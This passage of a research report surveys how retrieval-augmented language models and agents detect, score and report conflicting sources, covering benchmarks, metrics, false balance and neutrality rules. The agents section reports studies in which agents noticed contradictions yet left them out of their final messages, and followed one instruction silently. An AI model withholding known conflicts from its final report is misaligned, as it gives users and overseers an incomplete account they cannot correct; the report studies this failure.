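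Shin and colleagues treat questions as conflicts when exactly one of the two sources has the answer. In this report's terms, the other source may simply be ignorant. The training also teaches both components to predict the same category for each question. If both learned it perfectly, they would always agree and κ would always be zero. The gains may therefore come mainly from teaching the model when its sources are adequate, which is valuable but is a different skill from recognising a contradiction.

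### Conflict among passages

EvidentialRAG comes closer to measuring conflict, because it compares the answers that passages support. A small model, Llama 3 8B, reads each of five retrieved passages, extracts the answer and estimates how strongly the passage supports it. The system merges different wordings of the same answer, so that "NYC" and "New York City" don't count as a disagreement. It then combines the passages with a rule that counts 60% of the conflict between them as ignorance. The resulting ignorance score determines the response.

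| Ignorance score | Response |
|---|---|
| Below 0.35 | Answer directly |
| 0.35 to 0.65 | Explain that the sources disagree |
| 0.65 or above | Decline to give a definite answer |

Hossain and colleagues tested the system on CRAG, a set of questions for retrieval systems, using questions with unreliable or contradictory passages. They compared the system with Corrective RAG, which checks the quality of retrieved passages but doesn't measure the conflict between them.

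| Result on the ambiguous CRAG questions | Corrective RAG | EvidentialRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with an unsupported or contradicted claim | 45.3% | 34.8% |
| Conflicts that the response acknowledged and summarised | 35.2% | 51.2% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.154 | 0.122 |
| Responses that declined to answer | 25.1% | 39.2% |

EvidentialRAG declined to answer more often, which can reduce false claims, but this probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. With higher thresholds of 0.50 and 0.80, it declined only 28.4% of the time, and the share of responses with a bad claim fell further, to 32.1%. On MuSiQue, where the passages don't contradict each other, it declined less often than Corrective RAG (5.2% compared with 12.5%) and was nearly as accurate.

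The weak point is that one score has to represent both conflict and ignorance. In the earlier example, two passages each put 0.9 on a different date and leave 0.1 undecided. The conflict is 0.81, so the ignorance score is 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.81, or about 0.50, and the system correctly explains that the sources disagree. If two vague passages instead each put 0.3 on the same date and leave 0.7 undecided, there is no conflict, but the ignorance score is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The system would again explain that the sources disagree, although they agree.

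The model that writes the response also receives the combined beliefs, which are about 0.25 for each date in the first case and 0.51 for a single date in the second. The model might therefore detect that there is nothing to explain, but its instructions would suggest that there is.

EvidentialRAG calculates the average conflict between pairs of passages but uses it only as a diagnostic. It would distinguish conflict from ignorance with almost no extra computation if it used that figure to decide whether to describe a disagreement, and used the ignorance left before any conflict is added to decide whether to search for more evidence. The conflict figure would still depend on how accurately the small model extracts claims from each passage. On 100 human-annotated passages, the model extracted the right claim 91.4% of the time, and a misread date can create a false conflict or hide a real one.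 The system also treats all passages as equally reliable, so it can detect that two pages disagree about Nixon's retirement but not that one of them is supported by the service record.

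## What a model should say when readings conflict

When a system finds that its information supports incompatible answers, it has to decide what to tell the user. "Sources disagree" fairly describes the two published dates for Nixon's retirement. It would be misleading if one of the sources were a forgery, and it wouldn't help a user who had only forgotten to say which Georgia they meant.

### Matching the response to the cause

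The best response depends on why the answers differ, or why there is no good answer.

| Cause | Example | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Too little information | An obscure person's birthday | Search, and admit to not knowing if the search finds nothing |
| A false source | An altered copy of the page about Chartreuse | Discard it and answer from the other source |
| An outdated source | Old and new counts of known exoplanets | Give the latest count and its date |
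| An ambiguous question | The capital of Georgia | Ask which Georgia, or answer for both |
| A missing frame | Two countries' guidelines recommend different drugs | Say which drug goes with which country |
| Credible sources that disagree about a fact | Nixon's retirement date | Give both dates and their sources |
| No agreed truth | How much wetland the Guadiana basin should have | Give the relevant facts, then the main positions and the reasons for them |

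When a question has only a few possible readings, answering each one can be better than asking the user to clarify. If the user asks for the capital of Georgia, "Tbilisi if you mean the country, Atlanta if you mean the US state" takes one line and spares them another message. A model asked for a watermelon's exact weight has to ask for clarification, because no answer could cover every watermelon. Asking also makes sense when a wrong guess could do harm, as it could with the drugs.

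Naming the frame is useful even when the model assigns it a very high probability. A patient who reads "In country A, doctors recommend this drug" can notice if the answer is for the wrong country. If the answer is only "Doctors recommend this drug", the patient can't tell which country it applies to.

A model can report a disagreement about a fact and still say which answer is more likely. *Don't Pick a Winner* recommends stating what the retrieved text and the model's memory each support, then committing to one answer after weighing both how often retrieved text is right and the evidence in the particular case. In one of its examples, from May 2024, a search engine advised people to add glue to pizza sauce because it had retrieved a joke from a forum.

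Suppose that when a retrieved page and the model's memory disagree, the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of the page. If the page shows signs of being a joke, and such signs are 30 times as common on wrong pages as on right ones, the odds become 9 to 30, and the page has only a 23% chance of being right. A rule that always favours the same source can't make this adjustment. On questions that the model answered correctly from memory, AdaCAD, a method that follows such a rule, gave a wrong answer for 70% of the misleading passages, compared with 20% for a model that simply read them.

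### Expected answers for different kinds of conflict

In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) built a test on the premise that different kinds of conflict need different answers. They collected 458 search queries with about nine Google results each. Two annotators labelled the kind of conflict in each set of results and resolved their disagreements, and a third reviewed the labels. Each kind of conflict has an expected behaviour, and a language model judged whether answers followed it. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash, in its reasoning mode, followed the expected behaviour.

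| Kind of conflict | Expected behaviour | Queries | Not told the kind | Predicted the kind first | Told the correct kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Answer directly, without adding doubt | 161 | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Complementary information | Combine the answers without presenting a debate | 115 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Conflicting opinions or research | Summarise the debate neutrally | 115 | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |
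| Outdated information or misinformation | Give the current or correct answer | 67 | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |

Answers are complementary if one person could accept them all. Buses can be faster than cars in one city and slower in another, so pages that disagree about which is faster may both be right. The researchers classified the question of whether fasting helps people with diabetes as conflicting research, but the two categories are not sharply separated. If fasting helps some patients and harms others, sources that disagree about it may also be complementary.

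Across the six models tested, 59% to 68% of answers followed the expected behaviour when the prompt didn't mention kinds of conflict. Telling the models the correct kind of conflict raised this share by 24 percentage points on average, but having them predict the kind first raised it by only 9. The best model predicted the kind correctly for 65% of queries.

On contested questions, models often wrongly gave only one viewpoint or clearly favoured one. They also often expressed needless doubt when sources agreed or differed only because some were old. When asked how many people had been on the International Space Station, one model presented 258 and "over 260" as conflicting figures. A better answer gave 279 as of March 2024 and described the lower figures as older.

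The size of these failures is uncertain. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on 406 of the queries, using Gemini 2.5 Flash without its reasoning mode, and got much higher scores.

| What the model knew about the kind of conflict | Original study | Rerun, main judge | Rerun, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.7% | 87.9% | 91.1% |
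| A prediction by the same model | 75.1% | 91.6% | 89.7% |
| The correct kind | 88.0% | 95.3% | 96.8% |

People agreed with each of the three judges on about nine in ten of the answers they checked, so these checks don't explain the gap. Knowing the correct kind helped under every judge, but the model's own prediction helped under only two. In the rerun, the prompt also described the expected behaviour for each kind, so part of the gain comes from the model following instructions.

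Newer models are somewhat better at recognising why sources conflict. Khatri and colleagues found that Gemini 3.8 Flash correctly identified the type of conflict for 70% of queries, compared with 61% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But misinformation remains hard to recognise. The original collection contained only five examples of it, so the researchers took 96 queries whose results agreed and planted a wrong answer in one result for each. Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled 52% of these cases as misinformation and another 20% as some other type of conflict. A system that acted on those other labels might present the planted error as a second viewpoint.

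### Counting claims that ignore a conflict

ConflictScore, the measure by Liu and colleagues, estimates how far an answer ignores disagreement among its source documents.

1. A language model splits the answer into short factual claims.
2. It compares each claim with each document and labels the document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. A document that supports only part of a claim still counts as support.
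3. Two formulas combine the labels. A claim is conflicted if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it.

If an answer has N claims, and claim i has S_i supporting and C_i contradicting documents, the formulas are

CS-C = (number of conflicted claims) / N

CS-R = (1/N) × Σ C_i / (S_i + C_i).

CS-C measures how much of the answer is in dispute, and CS-R measures how strongly the documents oppose it. Lower scores are better. In the researchers' example, four of an answer's six claims are conflicted, so CS-C is 4/6, or 0.67. CS-R is 0.38. Every claim has at least one supporting document, so the two claims without a conflict add nothing to CS-R. The other four therefore average 6 × 0.38 / 4 = 0.57, so on average slightly more than half of the relevant documents contradict each one. FActScore, an older measure, would give this answer a perfect score because it checks only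 whether some document supports each claim.

Including the exceptions can lower an answer's score. "Everyone should get vaccinated" conflicts with documents that advise some people against it for medical reasons. A sentence that recommends vaccination for most people and names those exceptions gets at least partial support from both these documents and the ones that recommend vaccination.

The labelling step is accurate. On 2,293 test items, Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly judged whether a claim was conflicted 93.5% of the time. It correctly identified 90% of the conflicted claims and 98% of the others. The researchers reviewed 50 of the errors and attributed 28 to mistakes in the reference labels.

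They then tested whether asking for balance improves the answers. Three models wrote short reports from conflicting documents, 100 for each type of prompt. One prompt didn't mention conflict, another told the model to hedge and consider all perspectives, and a third added detailed rules, such as attributing information to its source. The table shows the average CS-C.

| Model | No mention of conflict | Told to hedge | Detailed rules |
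|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.502 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.527 | 0.510 | 0.512 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.539 | 0.520 | 0.558 |

The instructions barely changed the scores, and the detailed rules made Qwen's worse. But the measure may miss some improvement. Suppose a report says that history.com gives one date for Nixon's retirement and Wikipedia gives another. If the first step splits this into two claims, each source may seem to contradict the claim about the other. The report could then score as badly as one that gave a single date and ignored the disagreement. Liu and colleagues suspect that detailed attribution had this effect.

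The score also treats all documents as equally reliable. If the altered page about Chartreuse remained among the sources, a correct answer that ignored it would count as conflicted. So a low score is a sensible goal only after someone has removed the false documents.

Telling a model which of its claims were conflicted and asking it to answer again worked better. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, this raised the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from 84.9% to 89.0% and that of three other models by 1.0 to 2.4 percentage points. A general instruction to consider the evidence helped less. The second attempt could also introduce errors. One model first answered correctly that Singapore bans only the import and sale of chewing gum, then changed its answer because several documents wrongly stated that chewing it was illegal.

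### Conflicts that agents notice but do not report

An agent is a language model with software that lets it search, run code and use other tools over many steps. Its user often reads only the final message, and so may never learn of a conflict that the agent noticed earlier but left out of that message.

*Accurate but Not Humble* (Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) uses three measures to test five configurations: Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenHands with GPT-5, Nemotron-ToolOrchestra with an 8-billion-parameter model, and Qwen-Agent with two sizes of Qwen3.5.

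- **Identify** measures whether the agent recognises a specific conflict or gap before its final message. The score falls if it misses conflicts or reports them where the researchers expected none.
- **Solve** is how often an agent that has recognised a problem then makes a new tool call, without repeating earlier ones, and finishes the task. It gives credit for the attempt even if the answer is wrong.
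- **Escalate** is the share of wrong answers to conflict questions in which the final message tells the user about a specific disagreement or alternative. "I'm not certain" doesn't count.

In the controlled test, agents received a question with two passages that either agreed or contradicted each other. Some of the questions came from WikiContradict. The table shows the agents' accuracy.

| Agent | Passages agree | Passages conflict |
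|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-ToolOrchestra | 39.0% | 3.0% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 58.4% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-Agent, 9 billion parameters | 65.0% | 4.0% |
| Qwen-Agent, 27 billion parameters | 60.0% | 6.5% |

All four lost more than 30 percentage points. Claude Code has no result because the test used only questions that a model answered consistently from memory, and Sonnet 4.6 answered none consistently.

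The loss is suspiciously large, because if one passage in each pair contained the correct answer, an agent that picked a passage at random would be right about half the time. The scoring may be partly responsible. The study instructs its model judge to accept an answer only if it covers every reference answer. If these figures were scored as strictly, the agents may have lost most of their points for giving only one side of a conflict rather than for choosing the wrong side.

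The researchers also used longer research tasks, choosing questions for which the model confidently remembered a wrong answer. Claude Code scored 90 out of 100 on Identify in BrowseComp, a set of difficult web searches. It got about 52 of the 116 conflict questions wrong, and none of the final messages giving those wrong answers mentioned a specific conflict. Across the agents, in runs that ended in a wrong answer, the right answer had most often first appeared in the first tenth of the steps.

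However, an agent can mention the right answer without recognising a conflict, and GPT-5 scored zero on Identify in one set of tasks. The task format may also discourage explanations, since an answer that gives only a name or number automatically counts as a failure to escalate.

An instruction to acknowledge unresolved conflicts raised GPT-5's Escalate score from 1.6% to 60.7% and Claude Code's from 13.9% to 60.8% on MoNaCo, a set of questions that require information from many documents. But accuracy fell from 30.1% to 23.2% for GPT-5 and from 8.3% to 3.7% for Claude Code. Sun and colleagues didn't test whether these falls were larger than chance would produce, so it's unclear how much the instruction itself lowered accuracy. On BrowseComp, Claude Code's Escalate score reached only 3.9% with the instruction.

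Like Kalai and colleagues, they suggest that training and benchmarks discourage models from reporting doubt. The training method of Ma and colleagues, described earlier, could have this effect because it gives a reward of 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. An answer that reported both of Nixon's dates would get 0.

Failing to disclose a conflict matters more when an agent acts on one side of it. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (Pandey, 2026) tested three models on contradictory instructions from two legitimate sources, a memory of the user's preferences and a file of standard procedures. For example, the memory named one server for installing an application and the file required another. In 89% of 1,383 runs, the agent did not mention the contradiction. Placing the file closer to the task made models follow it more often in factual and procedural conflicts,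 although its position has no bearing on which instruction is right. If one source forbids changing a database without approval and the other requires an immediate change, the agent should ask before acting, because explaining afterwards may be too late.

### Several positions and the risk of false balance

When the facts don't settle a question, a model that gives only one position is promoting it. For example, an answer about moving water to or from the Guadiana basin that described only the farmers' case would not help a reader understand why anyone objects. A model's preferences also reach far more people than one adviser's would.

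Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, add that people who disagree still need sources of information that both sides trust. They define a neutral answer as one that both sides approve of as equally as possible, among those that can't gain approval from one side without losing some from the other. Suppose answer A has approval scores of 0.9 and 0.3 from the two sides, B has 0.7 and 0.7, and C has 0.5 and 0.5. B is the neutral answer, because A favours one side and both sides prefer B to C.

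In the study, 7,434 people in the US rated answers on 20 issues, such as abortion and gun control. Answers with a short paragraph for each side met the definition most often, and approval of them differed between the sides by less than 5% on average. Their approval was less than 10% lower than that of one-sided answers that agreed with the reader. The default answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama models received more approval from liberals on average, but Grok's did not.

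The researchers chose questions about values, such as whether to support carbon taxes, and left out factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing. Approval would be a poor test for a factual question, because both sides could approve of a wrong answer.

The main objection to presenting several positions is that it can produce false balance, which means treating opposing views as equally credible when the evidence clearly favours one. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) gives the example of a text that accepts that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii but treats continued doubt as equally reasonable. It attributes the problem to handling checkable facts according to a principle that suits opinions.

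The test by Cattan and colleagues doesn't fully avoid this problem. Its category for conflicting opinions also includes contradictory research, and the expected response to both is a neutral summary. That suits a question about whether people are fundamentally good. But if nine large trials found that a drug worked and one small trial found that it didn't, a summary that gave both results equal weight would mislead patients.

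A model can avoid false balance by presenting positions in proportion to the evidence. According to the University of Waterloo's *Why People Are Confused About What Experts Really Think*, news organisations such as the BBC do this by reporting where most expert opinion lies alongside the conflicting views. For the Kennedy assassination, a model could report both official conclusions and add that scientists later rejected the sound recording that the House committee relied on heavily. This would give the reader a reason to weigh the conclusions differently.

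A model can also give a reading the wrong weight, for example by counting copied pages as separate sources. It should therefore give its reason for the weight, as in the Kennedy answer, so that the reader can check it. Evidence can't determine the weights for the part of a dispute that concerns values, as in the dispute over the Guadiana wetland.

Readers may not give the weights enough attention. *Can journalistic "false balance" distort public perception of consensus in expert opinion?* (2016) describes experiments in which people saw comments from two disagreeing experts and a full count of the experts on each side. Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance*, which reported on experiments about the same problem, concluded that quoting both sides makes people perceive a controversy even when they know there is a consensus. In a study described by Northwestern University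 (2022), however, emphasising the scientific consensus on climate change reduced the weight readers gave to people who deny it. Both results can be right if stating the consensus reduces the effect of quoting both sides but doesn't remove it. A model would then be sensible to state the consensus first and leave out discredited views the user hasn't asked about.

In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), none of three models moved towards false balance when users expressed scepticism about science. One, a Llama model, used almost three times as much language asserting the scientific consensus. This reaction protects settled facts, but it would be a fault if the user had found a real weakness in the evidence.

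### How readers respond to disagreement

People seem to accept balanced answers. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people who talked to a chatbot before joining a discussion gave a balanced one an average trust rating of 5.49, compared with 5.17 for one that reinforced their views and 4.56 for one that opposed them. An answer that admits some doubt can also be persuasive, though this helps only when the answer is right. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) found that detailed answers in a moderately confident tone changed people's beliefs the most.

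Readers who see a disagreement may reasonably want more information. In *First Impressions* (2026), 89.3% of readers felt sufficiently informed when an AI summary agreed with product reviews, compared with 80.6% when it contradicted them.

It is less clear that readers make better decisions when they are shown a disagreement. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people relied less on the majority view of a group of AI advisers when the advisers disagreed, but their decisions weren't necessarily more accurate. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI system based its advice on more than one kind of data. Showing people that parts of the advice disagreed didn't change their decisions, even though the disagreement helped predict when the advice was wrong. People may not have used this information because the display didn't explain what the disagreement meant.

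Readers can also mistake disagreement for thoroughness. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025) showed people several answers from the same model and found no significant effect on how they rated the system, but interviews suggested that varied answers could make its knowledge seem broader. That impression is fair if the answers cover different opinions, but not if they are different guesses at one person's birthday. A model should therefore explain why its answers differ and what the user could do about it, for example by checking Nixon's service record.

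### Government and company rules

A US executive order of 23 July 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), covers both ignorance and conflict in one clause. It requires language models bought by federal agencies to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory" (Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents, 2025). Because the clause specifies "reliable" information, a model doesn't have to express doubt on account of a forged page. The clause doesn't require the model to say whether information is missing or contradictory, so a vague warning that an answer may be wrong could arguably satisfy it for both Nixon's retirement date and the obscure birthday.

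Another clause requires models to be neutral and nonpartisan. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order's example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), a subject on which Americans disagree. A supplier therefore has to decide which statements about DEI are facts a truthful model should give and which are judgements it should leave out. The order applies only to government purchasing. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reported that the order also says the government should hesitate to regulate how AI models work in the private market.

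Stray and colleagues report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have used their own tests of neutrality to adjust their models but have disclosed little about the methods. They criticise the tests for measuring only liberal or conservative slant, for not checking how people judge the answers, and for not rigorously defining terms such as "bias" and "balance". A model could also pass a test of slant alone by refusing to discuss a topic such as carbon taxes, but the user would then learn nothing about the arguments on either side.
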